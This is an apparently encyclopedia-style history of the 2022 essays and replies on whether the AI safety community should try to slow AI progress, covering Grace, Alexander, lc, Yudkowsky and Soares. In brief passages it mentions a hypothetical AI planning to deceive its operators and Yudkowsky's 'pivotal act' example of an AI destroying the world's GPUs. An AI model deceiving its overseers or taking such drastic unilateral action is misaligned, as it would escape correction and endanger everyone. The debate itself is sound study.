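# The 2022 essays that argued for slowing AI, and the replies to them

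## The question of slowing AI in 2022

In 2022 a network of researchers, funders and writers who feared that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone began to argue publicly about whether to try to delay it. Until then, most of them had worked on making it safe. The best-known contribution was *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) by Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI and surveys the people who build it. Grace opens with a puzzle about how this network had spent its time.

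As Grace told it in a short invented dialogue, some people became convinced that AI might kill everyone and proposed to prevent this by designing an enormously powerful and perfectly good AI. They worked on that for a decade and a half, found it very hard and gave up. Others then asked whether somebody should try to stop people from building dangerous AI. The first group replied that this would mean coordinating a great many people, and that they were not so deluded as to attempt it. Grace thought people had judged the two projects by very different standards, because huge obstacles to designing a safe machine had attracted them to the work, while obstacles to delay had ended the discussion. Her own view on slowing AI was a tentative "probably". She also acknowledged that she had a limited view of a large community, and that people in Washington, for instance, might have had other conversations.

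### Who was arguing, and where

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and writers who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. They worried mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Members differed a good deal in their "timelines", or estimates of when AGI would arrive. Patient theoretical work was practical for someone who expected AGI around 2060, but not for someone who expected it by 2030. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, three members who wrote about the community's strategy in November 2022, worked from a guess that AGI would arrive in five to fifteen years.

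Two writers had done much to create the community: the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Grace counts herself among the people they persuaded. By 2022 the community also included policy researchers, at places such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, as well as grantmakers and organisers who recruited newcomers. The 28 people Grace thanks by name in her essay give some idea of this mix and of how closely members knew one another. They include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on risks to humanity's survival; Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind; David Krueger, an academic in machine learning; and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong.

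Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Another venue was the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Readers of both sites vote on posts and write long comments, so there is a record of how each essay was received. Personal blogs mattered as well, especially *Astral Codex Ten*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, and *Cold Takes*, by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

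These sites preserve more of the technical researchers' side of the conversation than the policy side, much of which was private. Larsen and colleagues said they had less experience with people who worked on governance, and that some of their ideas might already be common among those people. Alexander asked policy researchers what the plan was. Some told him they thought somebody else was working on it, and others said it might be a secret.

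### Friends in the companies

Members of the community divided technical work on AI into two kinds. One is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. This is hard because a system can behave well in training for the wrong reason. Larsen and colleagues point to an experiment led by Lauro Langosco, in which an agent practised on levels of a video game where a coin always lay at the far right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned to run right rather than to fetch the coin.

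Capabilities work is research that makes AI systems more powerful, as distinct from research that makes them safer. A small example comes from PaLM, a language model that Google described in April 2022. A change to the model's internal layout let it train about 15% faster, and once Google had published the change, every competitor could use it.

Many people worked on both AI safety and AI capabilities, or worked on one alongside people doing the other. In August 2022, Scott Alexander compared this on Astral Codex Ten to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental campaigners were equal members and went to the same parties. He pointed out that two of the largest AI safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two largest capabilities companies.

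He traced this to how the companies began. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had worried about AI safety well before the company existed and had written about superintelligence in his 2007 doctoral thesis. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, had said it might be best to pause as superintelligence came close and study the systems in minute detail. OpenAI's founders, who included Elon Musk and Sam Altman, presented their company as a safeguard against dangerous AI. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found Anthropic, which they billed as a more careful rival. Anthropic raised $580 million, and by Alexander's account most of that came from effective altruists and from rationalists, as the people around LessWrong are often known.

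The ties themselves are not in doubt, but some of this history is guesswork about motives, as Alexander acknowledged. He speculated that DeepMind's founders had hoped to gather the best researchers under cautious leaders so that nobody would need to hurry. He admitted that he could not fully explain OpenAI, whose creation probably started the race that such a plan would have avoided.

People worried about AI had ordinary reasons to work at one of these companies. The companies had the most advanced models, paid for safety research, and let their safety teams use those models. An employee could also hope to influence how carefully the company proceeded. Many people saw building AI and aligning it as complementary tasks, just as an aircraft maker both builds planes and keeps them from crashing. The companies' staff also had contacts elsewhere. Larsen and colleagues mention a retreat that Anthropic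 had recently organised for researchers from several companies and outside groups who study the inner workings of trained networks. Proposing to slow AI therefore meant, in practice, proposing to slow the work of friends and former colleagues.

### Slowing AI and declining to speed it up

Slowing AI, in the broad sense, is any action meant to delay dangerous AI, from moving funds elsewhere to halting a class of research. Grace distinguished three forms it could take:

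- AI progress in general loses speed, as it would if funding for the whole field fell.
- People and money move from riskier work to other work, for instance away from very large models.
- Researchers halt a category of work until they can be confident that it is safe, which for some systems might mean for good.

The last of these is aimed at safety, with delay as a side effect. Grace included it deliberately because requiring proof of safety before a given step delays that step.

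Late in 2022 some writers preferred the term "buying time" for work that delays dangerous AI so that safety research can get further. Larsen and colleagues used the term very broadly, to include talks to company staff about the risks, tests that could reveal dangerous behaviour in a model before its release, and papers that turn a vague worry into an experiment, as Langosco's did. They guessed that about a fifth of alignment researchers were already buying time in this broad sense.

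A related idea, differential progress, had been respectable for years. It means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology so that the protection is ready first, and the order of arrival matters more than the overall speed. *Why slow progress is more dangerous than fast progress* gives an example from road safety. If someone had invented the seat belt ten years earlier, thousands of people would have lived, and a society with foresight might want seat belts and traffic lights before it fills its roads with cars.

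Speeding up safety research and slowing AI can serve the same purpose. Suppose that a reliable method of alignment needs twenty more years of research at the present pace, but some company will build AGI in fifteen. Safety researchers could have the method ready in time by working a third faster, or somebody could delay AGI by five years. Either would work in principle, but the community put nearly all its effort into speeding up the research.

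Grace noted that "don't actively speed up AI progress" was a popular principle among people worried about extinction. Many were also willing to discuss a coordinated slowdown later, for example when a company was about to deploy a dangerous system. She found a lack of work on slowing AI now that was openly described as such.

Part of the explanation is that people can avoid speeding AI up without anyone else's agreement. A researcher can turn down a job, and a grantmaker can decline an application. Slowing AI, however, means getting others to give something up. Grace observed that this feels like obstructing somebody else's project, so people hold it to a higher standard of proof than they apply to a project of their own. The phrase "slowing AI" also made some people think of sabotage or terrorism, and people who loved technology disliked being on the side of the Luddites.

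Even the modest principle was hard to reconcile with what the community did. If Alexander's history is right, people worried about AI had helped to found, staff and finance the leading AI companies. Some of them could answer that having a careful company in the lead was itself a form of protection. That defense depends on who builds AGI and leaves open how soon it is built.

Before 2023, the common view in the AI safety community was that trying to slow AI was infeasible or would backfire. A LessWrong user writing as "Norman Borlaug" argued against this view in 2022, in *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*. A year later, the same writer recalled that most people had thought slowing AI was impossible or undesirable, for some good reasons and many that looked poor in hindsight.

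One fear was that slowing AI would backfire by creating an overhang, which is unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a delay and allows a sudden jump when the delay ends. For example, if a government banned the training of very large models for five years while factories kept making better chips, a company could train a system far beyond any earlier one as soon as the ban ended. Safety researchers would have had no chance to study the sizes in between.

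Some people expected restraint to be easier after a warning shot, an AI accident serious enough to alarm the public but not to end the world. An example might be an AI system knocking out the internet for several days.

Whether rival AI developers could hold back together depended in part on whether they were in a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road are in this position, because either side is fine as long as both follow the same rule. If AI developers are in a similar position, each will hold back when confident that the others will too. But if each gains by pressing on whatever the others do, assurances that the others will hold back do little to change its choice.

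### The texts and their dates

The question of slowing AI was more familiar than Grace's picture of a neglected subject suggests. When Alexander published *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* in August 2022, readers already asked him why the movement did not oppose AI companies more often than they asked him anything else about AI safety. He thought the movement often asked itself this too. In a March 2023 note about the essay, he recalled that every few weeks someone would publish a call to slow AI that contained no specifics, everyone would agree with it, and nothing would get done. His account and Grace's are compatible if the question was familiar but detailed work on it was rare.

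The main texts, with the release of ChatGPT for orientation, run as follows.

- 2 April 2022: Yudkowsky, *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, a statement of deep pessimism about alignment.
- 5 April 2022: the pseudonymous "lc", *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, on persuading AGI researchers to stop.
- 5 April 2022: Rafael Harth, *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, on when pessimists should recommend other work.
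- June 2022: Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, on why alignment is so hard and restraint by the leading developers so brief a help.
- By early August 2022: "Norman Borlaug", on heavy regulation as a way to gain time.
- 8 August 2022: Alexander, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, with a reading the next day on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022).
- September 2022: Grace responds to Alexander in an interview with the podcaster Michaël Trazzi.
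- November 2022: Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, on moving researchers from alignment to buying time.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot open to the general public.
- December 2022: Alexander, *Perhaps It Is A Bad Thing...*, on the inability of the foremost AI developers to control their own systems.
- December 2022: Karnofsky, *Racing Through a Minefield*, on the problem of deploying AI safely amid competition.
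- 22 December 2022: Grace, *Let's think about slowing down AI*.
- Late December 2022 and January 2023: readers dispute Grace's essay in comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

Grace published her essay three weeks after ChatGPT's release, when many more people had begun to talk about AI, and it spread quickly. Within hours, peterhartree (2022), in *Katja Grace*, had linked to it on the Effective Altruism Forum and suggested reading it alongside recent posts by Karnofsky and Alexander. ChatGPT may have brought the essay some of its attention, but Grace was making the argument before the release. She wrote that she had discussed the subject over "the past many months", and one early reader later dated a first draft to around the middle of 2022. Alexander had linked to her interview with Trazzi on 18 September, ten weeks before ChatGPT came out.

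## The case against trying to slow AI

Scott Alexander's essay of August 2022 gathered most of the reasons that people in the AI safety community gave for not trying to slow AI progress. In its opening section, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, he uses a comparison with oil companies and environmentalists to tease the community. Many of its members believed that unaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knew how to align it, and that the best hope was to delay it until somebody did. These beliefs gave them an obvious reason to act more like Greenpeace.

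Alexander considered a mild version of that proposal. He ruled out anything violent or illegal, which he thought was the quickest way for a movement to lose all its support. His version involved being a little colder towards a friend who takes a job in capabilities research, and pressing for government regulation. People might want regulation because they trust the government to do it wisely, or because they expect it to be clumsy enough to hobble the industry. He granted that regulation could work, since in his view the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. His objections were mostly about who would slow down and who would carry on.

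### Careful companies and careless ones

Alexander wrote that AI policy researchers most feared a "race dynamic", in which many companies or governments compete to reach AGI first. Each would take the basic precautions needed to make its systems work, but would have little time for slower or more theoretical worries. The researchers would much rather see one team far enough ahead to study safety at its own pace and deploy nothing until it was confident. If that is the hope, it matters a good deal which team is ahead.

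Alexander argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt the ones that could be shamed, which in 2022 he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies listened to the community's arguments. If their leaders changed their minds, or enough of their employees quit, the lead would pass to companies just behind them that cared less, such as Facebook and Salesforce. He asked readers whether they would rather OpenAI got superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook got it in 2044. He thought OpenAI would probably try whatever half-finished alignment methods existed by then, even if that took some extra time and money. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about extinction irresponsible.

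The argument compares the chance of survival if a careful company builds superintelligence with the chance if a careless one builds it later. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company has a 10% chance of building it safely in 2030, that each further year of research adds one percentage point, and that a careless company always has half the chance of a careful one. OpenAI would then have a 20% chance in 2040 and Facebook a 12% chance in 2044, so the four-year delay makes things worse. But if the choice is between OpenAI in 2030 and Facebook in 2060, the delay raises the chance from 10% to 20%. Alexander called his dates made up and added that the real ones might be 2030 and 2060, in which case thirty years of research might produce alignment methods good enough to convince even the sceptics. His conclusion therefore depends on the gap between the leaders and their pursuers being short,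 and he did not estimate that gap.

The argument also depends on the careful companies staying careful, and Alexander was not sure they would. He wrote that Google had been stripping DeepMind of its autonomy, and he did not know whether the ideals of DeepMind's founders still had any force. He thought that Anthropic, too, would probably eventually build what it had warned against.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander restated the argument that if unaligned AI becomes able to destroy humanity at some level of power, companies that care about alignment have a reason to reach that level before companies that don't. He called this academic for now. Getting there first is only useful to a company that has some method of alignment to apply.

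Readers on LessWrong made the same argument about individual employees. They said that no campaign would persuade everyone to leave AI research, and that the people most worried about alignment would leave while the least worried stayed and built AGI.

### Regulation and China

A law could deal with Facebook, since it binds careless companies as well as careful ones. Alexander considered several approaches to regulation. People worried about alignment could join a coalition with campaigners for algorithmic fairness, conservatives hostile to technology, trade unions and civil libertarians. They could also support rules that the largest companies would welcome, under which only three firms could research AGI and had to do it slowly. He compared this with how big drug companies are comfortable with the Food and Drug Administration while smaller competitors struggle. Privacy rules could limit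 training data, and government-backed standards bodies could set safety standards that other countries might copy. As "a sort-of-libertarian", he hated the idea of a protected cartel, but he would accept it if nothing else worked.

He saw China as the difficulty, because American rules do not bind it and its government had called leadership in AI a cornerstone of national security. He therefore extended his question, asking readers to choose between OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 and China in 2048. An agreement with China, like those on arms control or climate, sounded extremely hard to him. But when he said so to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than aligning a superintelligence, and he conceded the point. That concession greatly weakens the argument, because it leaves China as a hard problem alongside alignment, which was also hard and which the community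 had been working on for years.

"Norman Borlaug" had called for heavy regulation, but some readers thought national rules could do harm even before China took the lead. If China seemed to be catching up while AI grew more important to the economy and the military, American politicians might drop the rules and push companies to go faster than they had before the rules. Within one country, responsible companies would probably obey a rule more faithfully than irresponsible ones. Alignment research might also become more productive as AGI came close, because researchers would have something like the real system to study. A rule that held the leaders back would then leave them less time close to AGI before a rival caught up. One reader who raised these worries conceded that a company with a comfortable lead could slow down somewhat without losing it.

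Others doubted that a regulator could define AGI research precisely enough to cover every dangerous project, since companies would have good reason to look for gaps in the definition. Arms control for software would be even harder. Missiles are difficult to hide, but a government would have to let foreign inspectors look deep inside its computer systems to prove that it was not training a forbidden model. Grace had also heard people say that regulators could not regulate advanced AI well because they did not understand it, and she replied that nobody did, partly because it did not exist yet.

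A year after *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, its author took a more specific position. The author thought it would be better to require new systems to pass a set of safety tests and be reasonably interpretable, meaning that people can work out what is going on inside them. Once enough people were convinced of the danger, the author also wanted a hard limit on the computing power used to train a system, with the limit falling as algorithms became more efficient. Such a limit avoids the need to define AGI research, though a government would still have to verify that others were keeping to it.

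### The value of friendly companies

Alexander then asked whether the community should stay allied with the AI companies or fight them. He saw several advantages in the alliance. Fighting the companies might end their support for safety research, and as allies they might cooperate on stopgaps. He knew of one team trying to get them to agree on a common policy for publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were at least listening. If Demis Hassabis meant what he sometimes said about slowing DeepMind down near superintelligence, other friendly companies might join him. The case for fighting seemed "pretty slim" to Alexander, because it would do the most damage to the companies closest to the community, do little to the others, and lose the advantages of the alliance.

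He also worried about recruitment. Most AI researchers outside the safety field were students, academics or open-source contributors who liked AI research and were neutral or friendly toward safety work. If the safety community did all it could to prevent AI research, these researchers might come to see its members the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile faction out to destroy their way of life.

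Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, had made a similar point about individual conversations in his reply to lc's proposal to persuade AGI researchers to stop. He imagined somebody cursing a capabilities researcher for hastening the apocalypse. The researcher tells the person to go away, believes from then on that they have already heard the argument and found it stupid, and is less willing to listen when somebody brings a better version later. Byrnes also thought that a movement built on sabotaging its enemies would attract the wrong people.

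Byrnes did not object to the researchers stopping, and said he might wish for it if he had a magic wand, at least until safety research was further along. He wanted to get there through patient teaching, good-faith argument, and research that might make the case for danger more rigorous. He noted that some reasonable people had followed all the arguments and still put the chance of catastrophe below 10%. He allowed more bluntness with researchers who already accepted the danger. His objection is to a way of approaching people, so it leaves a good deal of room for slowing AI by other means. It has little bearing on a funder who moves money elsewhere or a company that stops publishing its methods. He gave no evidence for his prediction about how researchers would react, though it is plausible that people would react that way if a stranger called their life's work a crime.

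Another commenter in the same discussion described an argument against calling for a ban that they had used for years but had given up by April 2022. Governments have struggled to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists nearly all agree about the damage. Things would be much worse if climatology did not exist and the only recognised experts on the effects of oil were petroleum engineers and oil executives. The commenter had argued that AI was in roughly that situation. They had concluded that it was best to persuade the industry itself, which would put AI in a better position than climate change, so they had to avoid antagonising it.

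Some people working with governments had a related reason for staying quiet. In a crisis, officials turn to experts they already trust and may accept drastic advice from them, as many did with lockdowns during the Covid pandemic. One LessWrong commenter suggested that AI policy researchers were trying to become those experts, and that a record of noisy activism might prevent this.

AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, argued that the alliance rests on more than tactics, because safety and capabilities researchers want much the same future. According to the reply, both tend to think that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the most useful tool for building it, and they disagree mainly about how hard alignment will be. Oil companies and most environmentalists share no such aim, since some environmentalists want less economic activity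 and others want abundant energy from sources other than fossil fuels. The reply compared AI safety researchers to a third group of environmentalists, who accept that fossil fuels are here to stay, work on cleaner coal and pipelines that leak less, and could be expected to mix socially with people from oil companies.

If that is right, some of the reluctance to slow AI came from wanting what AI might bring. Grace had also met people who asked her whether the plan was to never build powerful AI and die when the sun swallowed the Earth. She suspected a more personal motive too, because a delay of a few decades makes little difference to later generations, but people alive now who hope AI will give them very long lives could miss out. Others told her that advanced AI would reduce other risks to human survival by more than the risk it added. Alexander had examined a version of that claim from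 OpenAI's Sam Altman, which used asteroids as the example. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 0.0001% per century for an extinction-level asteroid impact and 10% for extinction from building AI too fast. Alexander thought the claim would be stronger if it used engineered plagues or nuclear war instead of asteroids.

### Yudkowsky on restraint and the deadline

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, which had little to do with allies, was that humanity would die shortly afterwards even if the leading companies held back.

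Eliezer Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* at the start of April 2022. Many readers wondered whether it was an April Fools' joke, and he endorsed a comment explaining that only the title and the answer to the final question were jokes. In the essay, he imagines a researcher at DeepMind who finds signs that a new system may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they can do, and nobody knows. They carry on because the evidence is uncertain and other AGI projects are close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic did back off, he wrote, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

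*AGI Ruin*, published in June, argued that AGI will come within reach of weaker and weaker developers, each with a smaller share of the world's computing power, because the chips needed to train AI are everywhere and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If all the powerful developers held back together, he argued, they would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth.

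If the developers closest to building a dangerous AGI hold back, the world gains the time between the date the first of them could have built it and the date the next developer outside the agreement can. With Alexander's made-up dates, restraint by OpenAI alone gains four years, and restraint by OpenAI and Facebook together gains eight. Yudkowsky expected better chips and algorithms to bring the later dates closer together, so each additional developer that joined the agreement would add less time.

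He thought a delay of a year or two would do little to help solve alignment. Scientists usually solve hard problems by failing many times, but he argued that the first serious failure with AGI would kill everyone, so people have to succeed on the first attempt that counts. He believed they would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but that a short delay would give them neither.

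The belief that restraint only postpones the danger also helps explain why the community had put so much effort into designing a very powerful AI of its own. On that view, somebody eventually has to stop everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky called an action that would achieve this a "pivotal act". His standard example was having an AI destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He did not recommend this, but used it to show roughly how powerful the AI would need to be. He thought any AI that powerful could also kill everyone if its makers had aligned it badly, so he saw no way to avoid solving alignment.

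The argument's weak point is its numbers. In April, Yudkowsky tentatively put the leaders' margin at about a year. In June he put it at two years, but elsewhere in the same essay he wrote of Facebook destroying the world six months later. He derived none of these figures from data. The size of the margin matters more to people who think alignment is five years away than to those who think it is a century away, and most of the community was more hopeful than he was.

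He still saw some value in restraint. In the April essay he proposed measuring any effort in "dignity points", a logarithmic scale on which each doubling of humanity's odds of survival earns one point. A delay that improved the odds from one in a thousand to two in a thousand would earn one point, the same as a research discovery with that effect. He listed DeepMind and Anthropic really backing off among the things that would let humanity die with more dignity. By this measure, slowing AI deserved some effort if it helped at all, and people could fairly compare it with alignment research, for which he also had very little hope.

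### Soares on warning shots

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, published in October 2022, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued that even a frightening accident would probably not make restraint possible later. Early in 2021 he had advised effective altruists to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. Covid had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. If governments could not agree after that to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, he did not expect them to agree on AI.

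Soares thought that gain-of-function research, which risks causing a pandemic, should have been much easier to restrict than AI. Governments fund much of that research, and few people have a financial stake in it. AI has enormous economic interests behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by the autumn of 2022, despite serious efforts, the world was not close to banning gain-of-function research.

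Another LessWrong user had drawn the opposite lesson in April, pointing out how quickly people began to care about gain-of-function research after Covid. Both observations can be true, since public concern rose but no ban followed. Covid is an imperfect comparison, though, because nobody had established that a laboratory caused the pandemic. If an AI system brought down the internet, there would be less doubt about which kind of technology was to blame. Soares also reported the reply that governments might not need to do anything very large or precise for AI to go well, which he said he did not really understand. His evidence was about governments agreeing on a difficult ban, so it is less relevant to a company's decision to hold back a model or a funder's decision to stop paying for one.

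### How the objections depend on one another

Some of these reasons conflict, although people often gave them together as if each strengthened the others. A campaign that could not slow anybody down could not give the lead to Facebook or China. People who feared losing to careless developers assumed that the campaign would slow OpenAI but not its rivals. Showing that rules can reach all the serious developers about equally would answer most of that fear, but not the worry that a delay would build up an overhang.

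Yudkowsky's pessimism is also hard to reconcile with Alexander's preference for careful companies. If nearly any developer who builds AGI will kill everyone, it matters little whether OpenAI or Facebook builds it first, and even a short delay is worth having for the extra years of life. The less hope a person has for the careful companies' alignment work, the less they have to lose by slowing those companies down and shrinking their lead.

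The objection that a campaign to slow AI would alienate allies holds up best without the others, because a failed campaign can offend people just as much as a successful one. If slowing AI is also impossible, the campaign would lose allies and achieve nothing. But how much goodwill it would lose depends on the method. Rules that the companies help to draft, which Alexander was willing to consider, might lose very little, while public shaming might lose a lot. Goodwill is valuable chiefly for the safety work it makes possible, so its value again depends on whether that work has a real chance of succeeding in time.

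When Michaël Trazzi published part of his interview with Grace as a rebuttal of *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Alexander wrote in September 2022 that he was not sure she was really against him, because he had intended the essay as an overview of different opinions. By March 2023, people were citing him as an authority for the view that slowing AI was bad. He asked them to stop, and wrote of slowing AI, "I'm not against it".

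## Challenges to that case from April to November 2022

Other writers had already been disputing the objections to slowing AI for four months when Scott Alexander collected them in August 2022. The first to reach a large audience was lc (2022), who published *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like* three days after Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post. lc shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment but drew a different conclusion, arguing that anyone who believed him should be looking for ways to delay AGI. LessWrong readers have given lc's essay 678 points, nearly twice as many as they gave Yudkowsky's.

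### Israel, Iran and DeepMind

lc took Israel's policy towards the Iranian nuclear programme as a model. Israel has elaborate missile defences, but it is a small country, and lc thought they were probably not the main part of its strategy. Israel also works to delay an Iranian bomb. It presses its allies to impose sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to get nuclear scientists to defect. An Israeli strategist would not be impressed to hear that all this was pointless because Iran would build a bomb eventually. Iran might never succeed, or might succeed only after everyone now living in Israel had died. Even a short delay would lengthen the life of every Israeli.

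In this comparison, alignment research is the missile defence. Many LessWrong users believed that AGI would be far worse than an Iranian bomb, and some thought that alignment research had almost no chance of succeeding. lc could not see why those users spent so little time trying to dissuade DeepMind's researchers. The users' goal was to prevent or delay a catastrophe, and a mathematical theory of agents was only one means to it. Rafael Harth raised a similar point about MIRI on the same day, in *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*. Harth wrote that if MIRI thought alignment was failing, it could have kept doing the work it was best at and told everyone else to try something different.

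One commenter objected that Iran is a single state with a limited stock of engineers and centrifuges, whereas AI research would continue no matter who dropped out, because other companies would hire the people who left DeepMind and researchers in neighbouring fields could retrain. lc answered that very few people could do work at DeepMind's level, and that the second tier of laboratories was already an order of magnitude less effective. lc also did not expect market demand to refill the posts, because shareholders gain little from research that a company gives away. In lc's view, senior people at large companies funded this research out of enthusiasm, which might fade if many researchers left on ethical grounds.

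lc did accept a limit. Once everyone knew that a company could build AGI by spending somewhere between $1 billion and $10 billion, delaying tactics would probably stop working, because DeepMind would have no secrets left to publish. lc therefore shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment but not his view of how quickly other developers would catch up. If five of them could do so within two years, emptying DeepMind would gain about two years at most. lc's evidence for a wider gap was an impression of how the laboratories compared, which is no firmer than Yudkowsky's own guesses.

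Another commenter thought it absurd to compare a state's campaign with a "ragtag amateur effort" against research that governments had an interest in. lc replied that private companies did most of that research and employed the kind of people who most often worry about extinction.

lc also had to consider whether pressure would make its targets more determined. Since Iran was already working on a bomb, lc thought that discouraging its scientists was unlikely to make matters worse. A reader pointed out that computer models built by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had predicted exactly this kind of harm from sanctions, which would destroy the opposition to the bomb inside Iran. Byrnes's warning about insulting capabilities researchers is a version of the same worry.

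### An hour on the EleutherAI server

lc had already tried persuasion once. EleutherAI is a nonprofit collective that releases large language models of the kind OpenAI keeps to itself, and lc had been surprised to find that most of its members agreed that AGI was dangerous. lc went into the alignment channel of its chat server and had a polite argument with Leo Gao and a couple of others for about an hour. By the end, some members had conceded that it was a mistake to publish a blog post on rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order in a language model. Some also admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing impressive work, however dangerous.

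Soon afterwards, EleutherAI began trying to use its models for alignment research. lc thought the conversation had helped but did not know whether it had made any long-term difference. EleutherAI had already hinted at these plans in a blog post, so it might have gone ahead without the conversation. It was also easier to persuade than other labs might be. A commenter warned that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share EleutherAI's beliefs, and that telling them they were hastening everyone's death would go badly. lc agreed that each company would need its own approach.

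lc wanted somebody to found an organisation that could test different approaches, talk to researchers more than once and help those who left to find other careers. Several readers offered to help, and one circulated a spreadsheet for volunteers. Another offered to recommend the idea to the Future Fund, a grantmaker whose competition for project ideas had just closed.

Some readers feared that such a campaign would drive out only the conscientious employees. lc did not want anyone actually working on alignment at DeepMind to leave, but gave the others little credit for meaning well while they sped up AGI. lc compared keeping them there as a check on their colleagues to leaving Iran's nuclear scientists in their posts to restrain the more radical ones. lc also thought the campaign could do some good even if nobody resigned, since a newly worried researcher who stayed in the job out of inertia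 could push the company towards alignment work.

### The dispute over the word "taboo"

lc had learned from informal conversations that the community regarded this sort of thinking as taboo. One commenter denied it. They had been discussing the idea with various people on and off for five years, and those people took it seriously even when they disagreed. The commenter now favoured trying it, but wanted a well-coordinated group to do so after a lot of planning, because of the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each take some action alone, the person who most overrates its benefits is the likeliest to go ahead, and everyone else has to live with the results.

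Other readers recognised what lc meant. One described a wordless inhibition, like that of a customer very early in the Covid pandemic when a shop assistant asks why they are buying so many tins of food. Another thought effective altruists had an unwritten rule against alienating powerful groups, which they enforced strongly and almost never discussed. A third had always found the idea obvious and was surprised that people did not talk about it more. This commenter felt free to brainstorm but perhaps a little inhibited about acting, since a clumsy attempt could make it harder for everyone to cooperate.

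lc then withdrew the word, explaining that there had just been a lot of "weird resistance" to the idea. The essay now says "quasi-taboo".

All these accounts could be true if people discussed the idea in private and seldom wrote about it. lc knew of no earlier LessWrong post on the subject. After seeing how many people agreed with lc, one reader wondered whether there had ever been a real consensus against slowing AI. Perhaps people had mostly been signalling agreement with a view they thought everyone else held. The votes for lc's essay are weak evidence of this, because readers may have been rewarding lc for raising the subject, and voting did not commit them to acting on it.

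### Deliberate overregulation

*Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, which had appeared by early August under the username "Norman Borlaug", argued that governments should slow AI by deliberately overregulating it. At the time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI in about 13 years. The post criticized the community for betting everything on getting a few alignment researchers into the leading companies, where they would have to solve alignment before their colleagues in the next office switched on "the doomsday machine". It said that alignment research was worth doing, but that the problem might be unsolvable and the other strategies its author could think of also depended on nobody building AGI first.

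The Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* added a Twitter thread by Kerry Vaughan, who had been surprised that it was controversial to blame the AI companies for the community's main problem. Vaughan thought that people would eventually solve alignment given enough time, and that OpenAI and DeepMind existed to reduce that time. Some people trusted Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman not to deploy a system they could not align. Vaughan replied that the companies would still have used up the time, because every paper they published and every researcher they trained made it easier for others to build AGI. Consistent with lc's account of the resistance, several people in the community had told Vaughan that they basically agreed but that Vaughan, or at least leading effective altruists, should not be saying so.

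Vaughan's argument shows that Alexander, in offering a choice between OpenAI in 2040 and Facebook in 2044, assumes Facebook's date is fixed. But if Facebook could finish by 2044 only with OpenAI's papers and former employees, slowing OpenAI would also slow Facebook, and OpenAI, the careful company, would lose less of its lead.

Some replies on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that heavy rules might give the lead to China or to careless companies. One reader applied the same reasoning to companies that slow down voluntarily. If safety-minded staff persuaded their employer to go slower, the company would fall behind and its staff would lose their influence. The reader was therefore unsure how much it mattered, without regulation, that such people worked there. A second reader answered that they might help the industry regulate itself usefully. A third, who thought that companies usually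 promote self-regulation to prevent actual regulation, asked whether the second reader was a contractor for a major AI company. The second reader preferred not to disclose personal details and told readers to assume a conflict of interest.

One reader argued that slowing AGI is bad if AGI will be benign anyway, very good if it will be hostile but research can fix that, and irrelevant if it will be hostile and research cannot help. Someone disputed the last case, arguing that if AGI is certain to be hostile, the whole community should switch to delaying or stopping it. lc had made much the same point with the example of an Israeli strategist who counts each day without an Iranian bomb as a gain.

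A member of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about risks to human survival, thought people rejected regulation mainly because they assumed no practical rules could hold back every developer. As far as the member knew, nobody had properly investigated that assumption. The member wanted research on whether rules for software, hardware or data could do it, and on how to win enough public support for them.

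A year later, the original post's author turned to safety tests and a limit on computing power, and admitted having written the first version without much care and in some distress at how little anyone was doing.
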